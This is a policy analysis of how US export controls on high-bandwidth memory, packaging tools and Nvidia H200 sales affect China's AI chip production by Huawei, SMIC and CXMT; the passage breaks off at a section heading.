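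Fabrication still limits how good each chip is. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's Rubin chips fits about 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep that twofold lead through 2030. Poor yields widen the gap by pushing Huawei towards dies that are smaller as well as less dense. The better version of the Ascend 950 has about half the arithmetic performance of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Nvidia's B300 is rated at nearly seven times the 950's speed, partly because it has about twice as much logic silicon.

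Wafer supply could also limit output again. Epoch AI expects China's HBM supply to grow quickly by 2028. If Huawei responds by using more logic per gigabyte of memory, it will need more wafers for each chip, and access to TSMC would again let it make more chips as well as better ones.

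## High-bandwidth memory: the December 2024 rule and its results

By the end of 2025, Huawei could get more logic dies than it could pair with memory, in large part because of a rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced on 2 December 2024. The rule was the first to restrict high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as a separate product across all of China. Until then, Chinese designers could buy HBM in large volumes, mainly from Samsung.

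### How memory makers build a stack

AI chips often sit idle while they wait for data. Ordinary DRAM sits elsewhere on the circuit board and reaches the processor through relatively few connections. An HBM stack sits right beside the logic die, so it can have many more. Its bandwidth, the amount of data it can move per second, is:

bandwidth in GB/s = data connections × gigabits per second on each ÷ 8

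A stack of HBM4, the newest generation in commercial production, has 2,048 data connections. When each connection carries 8 gigabits per second, the minimum in the industry standard, the stack moves 2,048 gigabytes per second.

Zakaria (2025), in *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?*, describes the main parts and processes. In outline, a memory maker:

1. fabricates DRAM dies on a wafer, to stricter requirements than for ordinary memory
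2. etches holes 3 to 5 micrometres wide into the silicon and fills them with metal, which creates vertical connections called through-silicon vias
3. grinds the wafer thin and etches its back until the vias show
4. stacks between four and 16 dies on a base die, which routes data in and out and sets the upper limit on bandwidth
5. bonds the dies together, either one at a time with heat and pressure or all at once in an oven-like step, with a moulding compound to fill the gaps.

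The finished stack then goes to a packaging plant, which mounts it next to a logic die. Until then it is a separate product, so a government can stop it at the border without restricting sales of ordinary memory. There are also few sellers to supervise, since SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron account for 97% of HBM wafer production, according to AI Frontiers. Controlling HBM also appealed to Washington because Huawei already held millions of TSMC dies that no export control could take back, but it could not turn them into competitive AI chips without HBM.

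### What the rule restricts

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) identifies HBM by its "memory bandwidth density", which is bandwidth divided by the area of the stack or package. BIS chose density over total bandwidth so that companies could not get around the limit by using more, smaller stacks.

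| Bandwidth density (GB/s per mm²) | Treatment of sales to China |
|---|---|
| 2 or less | outside the HBM control |
| above 2 and below 3.3 | licence required, unless the sale qualifies for a special exception |
| 3.3 or more | licence required, with no such exception |

For a stack of 100 mm², the control would start above 200 GB/s and the exception would end at 330 GB/s. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* puts the start of the countrywide control at 3.3 GB/s per mm², but the rule sets it at 2, which every HBM stack then in production exceeded. The practical result is close to what CSIS describes. Chinese firms could still buy HBM2, a generation from 2016, under strict conditions, but lost legal access to HBM2E and everything newer.

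Those conditions are demanding. The seller must come from the United States or a listed allied country, sell directly to the company that designed the chip, and ship directly to the packaging plant. The finished product generally must not exceed the limits for AI chips. When the packager comes from neither the United States nor a listed partner country, it must send the packaged chips back to the seller, who counts the stacks inside. If more than 1% are missing, the seller has to explain the gap or report it to BIS.

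The foreign direct product rule extends the control to Samsung and SK Hynix. Chinese companies cannot avoid it by buying through subsidiaries abroad. By default, BIS refuses Chinese companies' licence applications and approves those for foreign companies' plants in China. The control covers only separate stacks. Once a packager has built the memory into a processor, the rules for that processor apply instead.

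### Tool controls and the missing memory maker

A ban on HBM stacks would become ineffective once Chinese firms could make their own, so BIS also restricted some of the tools for making them. The rule covers etching machines that cut deep, narrow vias at high speed, and machines that expose the vias from the back of the wafer. It also redefines advanced DRAM. The old definition used only the size of circuit features, so a plant could pack in more memory by stacking dies without counting as advanced. The new definition is based on the size of each memory cell and the amount of memory in a given area, so it covers HBM.

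Zakaria doubts that the etching controls will hold CXMT back, because the Chinese toolmakers AMEC and Naura already sell machines that appear good enough to etch vias. Accounts of the controls on bonding equipment conflict, but neither suggests that it was much of a barrier. Zakaria found no export controls on it, whereas Patel and colleagues said newer machines from the South Korean company Hanmi were restricted but thought older ones could do the job more slowly.

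The exemption that covers Dutch and Japanese tool exports applies to 33 countries, but not to South Korea or Taiwan. American rules therefore apply to Korean toolmakers even when they ship from South Korea.

The most important gap was that BIS left ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) out of that day's additions to the Entity List. CXMT is China's largest DRAM maker and its best hope for domestic HBM. AI Frontiers attributes the omission to Japanese lobbying on behalf of Tokyo Electron, which earns 45% of its revenue in China. CXMT went onto a narrower list that only stops the Pentagon from doing business with it. American suppliers still needed licences to equip plants that they knew made advanced DRAM, but an Entity List entry would have covered the whole company. CXMT had expected to be added and, according to Patel and colleagues, bought years' worth of tools in 2024 to prepare. It was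 still not on the Entity List in early 2026.

### Thirteen million stacks

American officials signalled HBM controls for about nine months before announcing them, then gave exporters until 31 December 2024 to comply. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung sent seven million stacks to China in the four weeks between the announcement and the deadline. They estimate that Samsung delivered 11.4 million stacks directly in all, and that China received 13 million from all suppliers and routes.

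AI Frontiers also gives a total of 13 million stacks but divides it differently, with seven million from the final month and six million that Huawei and Baidu had bought earlier from Samsung. SemiAnalysis also counts six million before the final month, but from all suppliers, so AI Frontiers may have credited Samsung with other companies' stacks, which would not affect the total.

Huawei's Ascend 910C uses eight stacks, so:

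13 million stacks ÷ 8 per chip ≈ 1.6 million chips

This is an upper limit, because packaging failures destroy good memory. If a fifth of packages failed, the same stock would make 1.3 million working packages. Other Chinese designers also took a share of the stock. Still, the seven million stacks that China obtained in December alone, during the four-week grace period, would fill 875,000 packages. That is about a year's supply, as Huawei shipped 805,000 Ascend chips of all types in 2025.

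Samsung had the HBM stacks to sell because it had failed to win much business from Western AI chip designers, and because HBM was not yet the bottleneck in global AI chip production. A year later, Chinese buyers rushing to stock up would probably have found far fewer stacks for sale.

Some HBM kept reaching China after the deadline. AI Frontiers describes intermediaries who exploited the different treatment of separate stacks and memory inside finished products. Patel and colleagues believed public exposure had ended one such scheme by September 2025. In June 2026, however, Wang, Xie and Patel judged in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* that Chinese companies were still getting foreign HBM3 through third countries. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of the volume. People familiar with the trade told Reuters that HBM could cost several times more through unofficial channels,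 which suggests these supplies are small relative to demand.

### Designing around the shortage

Huawei announced its own HBM at its Connect conference in September 2025, along with two versions of the Ascend 950 that use different memory. By Huawei's figures, the 950PR, planned for early 2026, has a memory bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes per second, about half that of the 910C, while the 950DT, planned for late 2026, has 4 terabytes per second.

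Huawei intends the 950PR for processing prompts and for recommendation systems, where slower memory does less harm. A language model processes many words of a prompt at once, so the chip's arithmetic speed limits how fast it runs. When the model generates an answer, it produces one piece of text at a time and has to fetch much of the model from memory for each piece, so memory bandwidth matters more.

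Earlier that month, Patel and colleagues had dismissed slower memory, such as that used in graphics cards and phones, as unsuitable for leading language models and large-scale services. The 950PR shows that a designer can avoid some of the penalty of slower memory by separating the work, though this does little for tasks that need high bandwidth throughout.

Huawei has not disclosed who makes its memory. Downing (2026), in *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*, noted in November that Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming the source. AI Frontiers suggested that the maker was CXMT, or Huawei itself with partners. *Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust?* (2026) describes reports, which Huawei denies, that the company is building DRAM plants with SwaySure, a state-controlled memory maker in Shenzhen.

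Peddie (2026) reports in *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM* that Huawei researchers will present a more ambitious design at a chip conference in February 2027. Their custom stack has 4,096 data connections, twice as many as HBM4, so each connection could run at half the speed for the same total bandwidth. The researchers join five layers by hybrid bonding, which connects the metal contacts directly and which the 2024 rule did not control. But presenting a design at a conference is far from mass-producing it, and in early December 2026 Huawei was asking prospective customers for its future Ascend 960DT to find their own HBM.

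### CXMT's slow progress

CXMT's HBM has taken longer than expected. In October 2025, Han and Li's *CXMT, Huawei align on HBM3 ahead of China's 2026 AI memory leap* reported that the company had delivered HBM3 samples to Huawei. Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* later reported that HBM3 had been delayed until the second half of 2026. Wang and colleagues thought CXMT might skip HBM3 and concentrate on HBM3E, which customers would want by 2027.

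Low yield is the main technical problem. Wang and colleagues model CXMT's eight-die HBM3 in two stages:

35% yield for the memory dies × 70% yield for stacking ≈ 25% overall

Taller stacks are harder to make. If the 70% yield came from eight equally risky bonding steps, each step would succeed about 96% of the time, and a 12-die stack would succeed only 59% of the time. The later steps may be riskier than the earlier ones, because heat and warping get worse as stacks grow.

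CXMT also has a commercial reason to limit its HBM production. Ordinary DRAM needs less wafer capacity per bit than HBM and earned higher margins during the 2026 memory shortage. CXMT's operating margin reached about 70% in the first quarter with almost no HBM sales. Wang and colleagues estimate that CXMT used only 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers per month for HBM at the end of 2025. They expect that number to reach about 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 in 2028, partly because they assume Beijing will press the company to make more.

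On 31 August 2026 The Information reported that CXMT had begun making HBM3E in small quantities and planned to expand in 2027. Reuters repeated the report and added that Cambricon and Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, were testing the memory. Tom's Hardware's headline was *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*; "risk production" is the industry's term for early runs on a process that is not yet ready for volume production.

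Reuters' *Exclusive-China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026), published on 28 October, described less progress. Two people familiar with the plans put yields at 20% to 30%, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. One expected limited production to begin within two months. At those yields, CXMT has to start 2.3 to 3.5 times as many units as SK Hynix for each one it can sell. In tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3, and it was likely to cost more than foreign equivalents.

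The August and October accounts can both be true if the August one referred to trial runs. On 25 November, Downing still found no Chinese company making HBM in volume. That counts against AI Frontiers' February estimate that Chinese firms would make about seven million units in 2026, and makes the earlier SemiAnalysis forecast of two million stacks look more realistic.

According to Zakaria, CXMT can probably improve its DRAM for two more generations with immersion DUV machines, as Micron did, but will then struggle without EUV. Base dies for HBM4 and later generations also work best on advanced logic processes, so CXMT would have to compete with Huawei for SMIC's scarce capacity. Zakaria therefore thinks CXMT could make a basic HBM4 but would find HBM4E difficult.

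### Did the rule hit the right stage?

HBM became China's bottleneck largely because of the rule. When BIS announced the rule, Huawei could buy all the stacks it wanted from Samsung, and HBM did not limit world output either. Officials chose a supply stage that Chinese firms could not soon replace and made it scarce. Memory became the limit about a year later, as Huawei used up its stockpile and SMIC expanded.

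The evidence that the December 2024 rule hurt China is fairly strong. China's request for relief from the HBM controls in the 2025 trade talks suggests this, although negotiators may ask for what they think they can get. Other evidence also supports it. CXMT is preparing to sell a product that fails most of the time, and customers are willing to test it. Popa (2026), in *CXMT to start AI memory production*, adds that Cambricon's latest sales missed expectations as chip supply tightened.

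Prices are harder to interpret. Huawei, Cambricon and two smaller Chinese designers raised their AI chip prices by 20% to 50% in September 2026 as memory costs rose. Memory had become more expensive everywhere, so the rule accounts for only part of the increase. The premium on unofficial HBM is better evidence of the rule's effect, because Chinese buyers pay it on top of the world price.

The global memory shortage has also strengthened the control in ways BIS did not plan. Wang and colleagues point out that memory makers with more orders than they can fill have less reason to risk breaking the law for Chinese customers. High prices for ordinary DRAM also give CXMT a reason to delay HBM. If memory prices fall, both effects will weaken, and CXMT will have spare wafers for HBM stacks.

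### Proposed repairs

AI Frontiers recommends that BIS issue future controls with as little warning as possible, even if some allies have not agreed. One objection is that Washington depends on those allies, especially South Korea, for enforcement. BIS also argued that companies needed time to classify their products. That argument is stronger for a long list of tools than for HBM, because every HBM stack on the market was above the threshold. BIS could have stopped sales to Chinese companies at once and given everyone else a grace period. The rule already included a temporary licence, valid until the end of 2026, for some HBM that non-Chinese companies use in their supply chains in China.

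AI Frontiers and SemiAnalysis both recommend putting CXMT on the Entity List. Japan is the main obstacle, because its laws give it less power than the United States has to restrict sales to a particular foreign company. AI Frontiers suggests that Washington could withdraw Japan's exemption as a last resort, which would provoke the same complaint about sovereignty that the Dutch have made over the MATCH Act. A listing would also work slowly, since an analysis cited by AI Frontiers found that CXMT probably had enough tools to make HBM through 2026 or 2027. CXMT is the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker, so slowing its ordinary production during a shortage could raise the price of phones and PCs outside China too.

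New controls could cover tools for hybrid bonding and for separating dies cleanly from a wafer. They would take effect before Chinese firms need this equipment in volume, when denying it costs foreign suppliers least. But many of CXMT's current problems come from a lack of skill. It has to stop thin dies from warping, develop a suitable moulding compound and improve the transistors around its memory cells. Foreign machines might speed this up, but Zakaria expects CXMT to solve most of these problems with practice.

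To improve enforcement, AI Frontiers proposes rewarding whistleblowers and raising BIS's budget by 60% to $303 million. CSIS notes that the agency has only a few hundred employees to oversee trillions of dollars of exports. More inspectors would help against smuggling but would not stop sales to China that the US government approves, such as those of Nvidia's H200, a finished chip that contains HBM.

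Patel and colleagues would extend the controls to the Chinese packaging companies JCET and Tongfu, because CXMT can outsource stacking to them. Both companies also package ordinary chips for foreign customers, so a ban on all equipment sales to them would disrupt much more than AI hardware. A narrower ban would require BIS to know which production lines handle HBM.

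## Advanced packaging: scarce worldwide, lightly controlled

Packaging limited Nvidia's output in 2024, when AI designers filled nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS lines. Wang's *Export Controls and HBM* put TSMC's share of world CoWoS capacity at about 90% that December. This scarcity apparently gave little leverage over China. Huawei could not use TSMC's packaging lines but still shipped about 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, and memory became the stage that limited its output.

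### Why China can package its own chips

Chip companies have outsourced packaging for decades, and the Chinese firms JCET, Tongfu and Huatian grew large doing this work. All three are listed as customers in the *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of Besi, a Dutch company whose machines attach dies to packages and to each other. Foreign chipmakers have also run assembly plants in China for some 30 years, as Besi's chief executive, Richard Blickman, told analysts in February 2026.

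Advanced packaging involves much larger features than chip fabrication. In the most advanced packages that use solder, the joints are 25 to 30 micrometres apart, more than 600 times the spacing of the densest wires on a 7 nm-class chip. An interposer usually holds wiring but no transistors, so a plant can print it with much older lithography machines than an AI logic die needs.

Packaging tools are also a small market. The research firm TechInsights estimated sales of assembly equipment at $5.1 billion in 2025, about 4% of all spending on chipmaking tools. The estimate excludes the etching and deposition machines used in both fabrication and advanced packaging, but it suggests that a packaging firm can expand for far less money than a foundry.

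### Where China still lags

In late 2024 Wang credited JCET and Tongfu with "CoWoS-like" capability but could not tell how well they would join Chinese memory to Chinese processors. Wang blamed China's lag more on underinvestment than on export controls. Investment has since risen, and Blickman described a significant increase in demand from Chinese packaging firms as the country builds AI data centres.

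The largest packages remain a weakness. A lithography machine can print a die of at most about 850 mm² in one exposure. Epoch AI reports that TSMC plans packages 5.5 times that area in 2026 and 14 times in 2028, or roughly 4,700 and 11,900 mm². Huawei will need bigger packages too. It has promised that the Ascend 970, due in 2028, will have four times the performance of the Ascend 950, but SMIC's next process should raise transistor density by only 20%. If the rest of the gain had to come from extra silicon, the 970 would need about 2,700 mm² of logic, or nearly seven dies of the size used in the 950.

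Each added part is another chance for a defect that ruins the package. If a plant attached each part successfully a hypothetical 98% of the time, a package with two logic dies and four memory stacks would work 89% of the time, and one with seven logic dies and eight stacks would work only 74% of the time.

Packaging can therefore reduce China's output even when its packaging lines have spare capacity. Epoch AI assumes 80% of Huawei's packages work. If that share rose to 90%, Huawei could make 12.5% more working chips from the same supply of HBM.

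### Joining dies without solder

Hybrid bonding replaces solder with direct contact between copper pads. A manufacturer sets the pads in a thin insulating layer on each die, polishes both surfaces almost perfectly flat, cleans them and presses them together. The insulating layers stick to each other, and heat then makes the copper expand and fuse. Without solder bumps, the pads can sit much closer together:

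connections per mm² = (1,000 ÷ spacing in micrometres)²

A spacing of 25 micrometres between connections gives 1,600 per square millimetre, and 2 micrometres gives 250,000. The machine has to place each die very precisely. Besi's current hybrid bonders are accurate to 100 nm, and the company has built a prototype for 50 nm.

Memory makers want hybrid bonding because it removes the gaps between layers, so more dies fit within a stack's permitted height, and the stack runs cooler. But it costs more, and they keep postponing it. In February 2026, Blickman expected all three HBM makers to test it during the year. By August, SK Hynix had postponed it until HBM5, according to the Dutch trade magazine Bits&Chips. In November, *What Does Besi Do?* (Sean, 2026) found that HBM had still not switched to hybrid bonding.

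### Huawei's plan to fold logic

Huawei has a more pressing use for the technique because SMIC cannot shrink transistors much further without EUV machines. Huawei plans to stack logic dies to fit two layers of transistors into the area of one, an approach it calls LogicFolding. Designers split a block of circuits between two dies, so some signals travel a short vertical distance instead of crossing the chip. Shorter wires need fewer buffers (circuits that boost a signal along the way), which saves space and power.

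Solder joints are too sparse for Huawei's LogicFolding design. HardverFokusz.hu's *Huawei LogicFolding* (2026) puts the number of hybrid bonds at more than 50 million. Solder joints spaced 25 micrometres apart would provide about 220,000 connections on a die the size of an earlier Huawei phone processor.

Huawei also hopes to bond memory directly onto logic. A conventional AI chip exchanges data with its memory through the edges of the logic die. Doubling the die's length and width quadruples its computing area but only doubles its edge length, so computing capacity grows faster than the memory connections. Bonding memory onto the die would spread the connections across its whole face, so they would grow in proportion to its area.

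*Huawei’s new Kirin processor first to use LogicFolding tech, firm says* (Deng, 2026) reported in July that LogicFolding would first appear in a phone chip. Huawei claims that the chip has 54% higher density and uses 41% less power. Its chip chief, He Tingbo, responded to doubts about heat in a September paper. According to Zhou (2026), in *Huawei's "Chip Queen" Explains Why Her Chip Overtaking Plan Can Succeed Technically*, the paper reports that the folded chip runs cooler than its flat predecessor.

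A teardown makes the achievement look more modest. Downing (2026), in *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says*, notes that the lower die of the Kirin 9050 Pro holds mostly cache and input/output circuits. Bùi, in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*, compares the design to AMD's method of stacking extra cache on a processor. Huawei has evidently learned to bond phone-sized dies for a commercial product. Splitting fast, hot logic across two large dies is harder, and Huawei doesn't plan to do it until the Ascend 990 in 2030. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to stack logic two years earlier, on a much denser process.

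Yield is the main reason to start with phones. At the defect rate that Epoch AI assumes for SMIC's phone dies, only 12% of 800 mm² dies would work. About half of two-layer stacks of phone dies would work, compared with about 1% of stacks of 800 mm² dies. These figures assume that the plant pairs dies without selecting the good ones, as it must when it bonds two whole wafers. The table also includes a die the size of the Ascend 950's and shows the results when a plant tests dies first and bonds only the good ones. It ignores failures in bonding itself.

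| Die | Single dies that work | Good stacks, whole wafers bonded | Good stacks, tested dies bonded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 137 mm² | 70% | 49% | 70% |
| 400 mm² | 35% | 12% | 35% |
| 800 mm² | 12% | about 1% | 12% |

Testing dies before stacking them yields about 40% more good stacks for phone dies, but about eight times as many for the largest dies. So an Ascend chip that used LogicFolding would probably need die-to-wafer bonders. These are different machines from the wafer-to-wafer bonders that Epoch AI thinks LogicFolding mostly depends on.

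### Which tools the controls cover

Epoch AI lists the equipment for each step of stacking and whether export controls apply.

| Step | Main suppliers | Controlled? |
|---|---|---|
| Etching vertical connections through the silicon | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Lam yes, Tokyo Electron no |
| Filling them with metal | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Yes |
| Thinning wafers | Disco, Tokyo Seimitsu | Limited restrictions |
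| Cutting wafers into dies | Disco, Panasonic, KLA and others | No |
| Temporary bonding and alignment | SUSS MicroTec, EV Group and others | No |
| Wafer-to-wafer bonding | EV Group | No |
| Die-to-wafer hybrid bonding | Besi, Applied Materials | No |
| Checking alignment and finding defects | KLA, Onto Innovation, Camtek | No |

A "no" means that no countrywide control applies. Rhodium Group notes that the December 2024 rules withhold a wider range of tools from 16 named organisations, including SMIC subsidiaries, plants linked to Huawei and the memory maker XMC. But Dutch toolmakers are exempt from the American rules on foreign-made equipment, so this does little to stop Besi from supplying them.

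Epoch AI concludes that Huawei faces few obstacles to stacking two layers, but more when it has to improve yields and add a third. The table supports the point about the third layer, since signals must then pass through the middle die and the controls cover much of the equipment for making those connections. It offers less support for the point about yields, because the tools that find defects are uncontrolled.

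### What Besi's sales reveal

China's share of Besi's revenue rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter, according to Epoch AI. A Deutsche Bank analyst quoted similar figures in February to Blickman, who did not dispute them. Based on the revenue in Besi's *BE Semiconductor Industries N.V. Announces Q4-25 and Full Year 2025 Results* (2026), those shares mean quarterly sales to China grew from about €39 million to €75 million.

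Part of that was a recovery. Stock Analysis' *BE Semiconductor Industries N.V. (ETR:BSI)* puts Besi's Chinese revenue at €204 million in 2024, a third of its total, so the fourth quarter of 2025 was nearly 50% higher than an average quarter of 2024. The figures also include sales to foreign companies' plants in China and cover every kind of machine that Besi sells. Blickman linked Chinese demand to packages that place dies side by side, which do not need hybrid bonding. The sales are good evidence that China is adding packaging capacity for AI chips, but they do not show how many hybrid bonders it has bought. EV Group, whose machines matter more for the folded phone chips, is private and publishes no accounts.

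### Controlling a tool before it matters

The proposal from AI Frontiers to restrict hybrid bonders before Chinese firms need them in volume would also cover tools that measure alignment between layers. Counting from the date of such a ban, its effect would last roughly:

length of shortage = time to replace the tool − time until China needs it − time that stocks last

Suppose a ban begins in early 2027 and Huawei needs bonders for the folded Ascend three years later. If Chinese toolmakers take six years from the start of the ban to produce a good substitute, the shortage lasts three years. Stockpiling enough machines for two years of production would cut the shortage to one year. If the substitute takes three years or less, there is no shortage. An early ban therefore limits stockpiling but gives Chinese toolmakers more time to develop a substitute before Huawei needs it.

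That drawback matters less because those toolmakers are already building machines without a ban. Naura unveiled a hybrid bonder in March 2026, and another Chinese company, Hwatsing, makes the polishing machines. Nobody has a good estimate of when their products will match foreign ones. Besi started work on hybrid bonding nearly ten years ago and had more than 130 machines in use by February 2026, yet Blickman still saw "a long way to go". He argued that many companies can place a die accurately and that preparing the surfaces is the hard part. He has an interest in that view, but it fits the slow progress of Chinese HBM, where practice has mattered as much as machines. China has some practice with hybrid bonding through the memory maker YMTC, which already uses it in flash memory. A ban would also push Chinese buyers to try Naura's machine. Besi now benefits from chipmakers' tendency, noted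 in its annual report, to stay with the supplier they first chose.

Allied companies hold a strong position for now. Every bonder supplier on Epoch AI's list is European or American, although the list doesn't give market shares. Blickman called Besi's share of the Chinese AI packaging market "very high", but that covers all its packaging machines. Applied Materials, which develops hybrid bonding equipment with Besi, bought 9% of the company, according to Semiconductor Digest. In October 2026 it planned to raise its stake to about 20%, Bits&Chips reported. The most likely gap in a ban is ASMPT, a Hong Kong-listed toolmaker based in Singapore. Logic and memory customers are testing its hybrid bonder, according to *电子行业ASMPT 26Q3跟踪报告* (鄢, 谌 and colleagues, 2026). A ban that left out ASMPT could give it the Chinese market.

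A ban would come too late for phone chips. Huawei already sells a folded one, so it or its suppliers must have a working bonding line, and those machines will last for years. Restricting die-to-wafer bonders would achieve more, because the large Ascend dies would need them. Losing Chinese orders would also hurt Besi less now, while demand is strong. Its new orders were €269.7 million in the first quarter (van Gerven, 2026, *Besi sees orders double on hybrid-bonding demand*) and €342.6 million in the third, almost twice the level of a year earlier (Kitson, 2026, *Chip company Besi sees order intake rise sharply thanks to strong demand*).

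But Besi also builds machines at a factory in Leshan, China, and export licensing would not cover machines both built and sold in China. The Dutch government would also have to control parts, software and technical help, and Beijing could retaliate against the factory.

Inspection tools may be a better early target than bonders. KLA and Onto Innovation are American and Camtek is Israeli, so Washington would need fewer partners. The effect could also come sooner, because poor inspection lowers package yield and wastes memory that China is already short of. But chipmakers use similar tools for ordinary chips, so a broad ban would affect many plants unrelated to AI.

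## The H200 decision: who gets output from a scarce stage

In December 2025, President Trump approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to Chinese firms, while BIS was restricting the parts and machines those firms need to make their own AI chips. The H200 is one generation behind Nvidia's main Blackwell line. The US government would get a 25% cut of the sales, as Stanciuc reports in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (2026). Every H200 uses memory and factory time that were scarce worldwide in 2026, so a chip made for a Chinese buyer could leave another customer waiting.

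### What the January 2026 rule allows

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January. BIS had previously presumed that it would deny licences to sell advanced computing chips to China. It now reviews applications case by case for chips that were already on sale in the United States and fall under two limits. A chip's memory bandwidth must be below 6,500 GB/s, and its total processing performance must be below 21,000. Total processing performance is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The H200 scores about 15,800 on this measure and the Blackwell B200 about 36,000.

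The exporter must also certify that:

- the sale will not delay any order from a US customer, for use in the United States, for any of the exporter's advanced chips
- foundries will not divert capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for US users
- total exports of the model to China and Macau will stay within 50% of the processing power shipped for US use since the model went on sale
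- the buyer will keep out military users and screen anyone who rents the chips remotely
- an independent American laboratory will test samples from every shipment.

The new policy covers only exports from the United States. An H200 sent directly from Taiwan to China still faces a presumption of denial, so Nvidia has to bring the chips into the United States first. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the United States raised tariffs on the same class of chips alongside the rule. Routing the chips through the United States therefore lets the government collect its 25%.

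IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a report from the think tank Institute for Progress, estimates how many H200s the cap would allow:

2.1 million sold worldwide × 75% used in the United States × 50% ≈ 790,000

IFP puts the ceiling at about a million chips after allowing for AMD's equivalent and for errors in the sales data. It calculates that this would give Chinese AI developers about four times the computing power China could produce itself in 2026. That multiple looks high, because Epoch AI's median estimate for Huawei alone is 1.5 million chips in 2026. If each has about half the computing power of an H200, a million H200s would equal roughly 1.3 times Huawei's output. Sales on that scale would still give China more than twice the computing power it would get from Huawei alone.

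The cap is a poor test of scarcity because it counts all past US shipments of a model. Recorded sales of the H200 and its predecessor, the H100, fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025. Nvidia could therefore export hundreds of thousands of H200s when few Americans were buying new ones. Any protection for US customers has to come from the two supply certifications.

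### Approvals without many deliveries

Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s by January 2026, while Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock. Beijing was less eager, and Trump's adviser David Sacks had said in December that China was "rejecting" the chip, according to Roy (2026), in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*. Nvidia made about 250,000 more, then stopped in early March because Chinese officials had not approved imports. It moved the factory capacity to its newer Vera Rubin chips, but Huang announced later in March that H200 production would restart.

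Washington kept issuing licences, and in July *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described a growing group of approved buyers. But that month Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

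The first sizeable deliveries followed in the summer. ByteDance and Tencent, two of China's largest internet companies, each received about 10,000 H200s, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), which carries a Reuters summary of Financial Times reporting. The United States had cleared each company to buy up to 100,000. Beijing wanted the companies to keep the hardware outside the mainland to protect demand for domestic chips, and told them they could ship it to Hong Kong. This option was of limited use because Hong Kong lacks the electricity to run so many H200s, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*.

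By November, H200s were piling up in Hong Kong while Beijing held back approvals. On 17 November, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped selling licensed chips from the H200's family to China. The 20,000 chips reported in August are under 3% of IFP's ceiling. A few other companies expected similar batches, but licensed sales, which exclude smuggled chips, had added little to China's computing power by December 2026. Chinese import policy had limited these sales much more than the American cap had.

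### When a sale to one buyer costs another

BIS did not explain how officials should judge whether an export harms US supply. IFP proposes a method that treats stock and new production separately.

For chips already in stock, a sale to China diverts supply if at least one US customer would have bought them at the price the Chinese buyer pays. Public evidence that a US customer would have done so is weak. Nvidia's large stock suggests that few customers wanted new H200s at the going price. Chinese buyers were reportedly paying about $27,000 each, compared with $30,000 to $34,000 on US websites, but some large American customers could pay as little as $17,000. Rental prices for H200s already in data centres rose from about $3.20 an hour at the end of 2024 to $4.00 a year later, so the chips were still useful. Only private price and order data could show whether an American buyer lost out.

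For new production, IFP sets three conditions, and a sale diverts supply only if all of them hold:

1. Chips for Chinese and US customers need at least one of the same manufacturing inputs.
2. At least one of those shared inputs is in short supply.
3. The input would otherwise have gone into chips for US customers.

The first condition can hold in two ways. Under "unit rivalry", two chips use the same part, so a part that goes into one can't go into the other. Under "capacity rivalry", they use different parts made on largely the same equipment. IFP sorts the H200's main competitors as follows.

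| Input for the H200 | Chips that need the same part or process | Chips that need the same factory capacity |
|---|---|---|
| HBM3E stacks with eight dies | Nvidia B200, AMD MI325X, Google TPU v7 | Chips with 12-die HBM3E stacks or HBM4 |
| Logic dies on Nvidia's version of TSMC's 4 nm process | None | B200 and most 3 nm chips, since the processes share 85–90% of their tools |
| CoWoS-S packaging | Google TPU v7, AMD MI355X | Chips that use other types of CoWoS, including the B200 |

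The difference affects how soon US customers would notice. Nvidia buys the same memory stacks for the H200 and the B200, so it can move them between the two chips without any change by its suppliers. Capacity rivalry takes longer to affect customers, because TSMC and the memory makers plan production months or years ahead. A short run of H200s might not change those plans, but steady Chinese demand could lead TSMC to keep 4 nm lines that it would otherwise convert to 3 nm.

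The shortages of 2026 make the second condition easy to meet. All three HBM makers had sold out for the year, and Micron said it could fill only half to two-thirds of customers' memory orders. The third condition is harder to prove because it concerns chips that nobody made. IFP's best evidence is Nvidia's decision in March to move capacity from the H200 to Vera Rubin when Chinese sales stalled. This shows that Nvidia was choosing between the two, although not every Rubin chip goes to an American data centre.

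If Nvidia makes H200s from its existing allotment, its Blackwell and Rubin customers wait longer. If it books extra capacity from suppliers that have none to spare, less is left for companies such as Google, Amazon, AMD or Apple. The certification about foundry capacity covers both cases, but Nvidia cannot know what TSMC would have made for somebody else. IFP therefore wants BIS to question TSMC and the memory makers directly.

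### How 100,000 H200s displace 75,000 B200s

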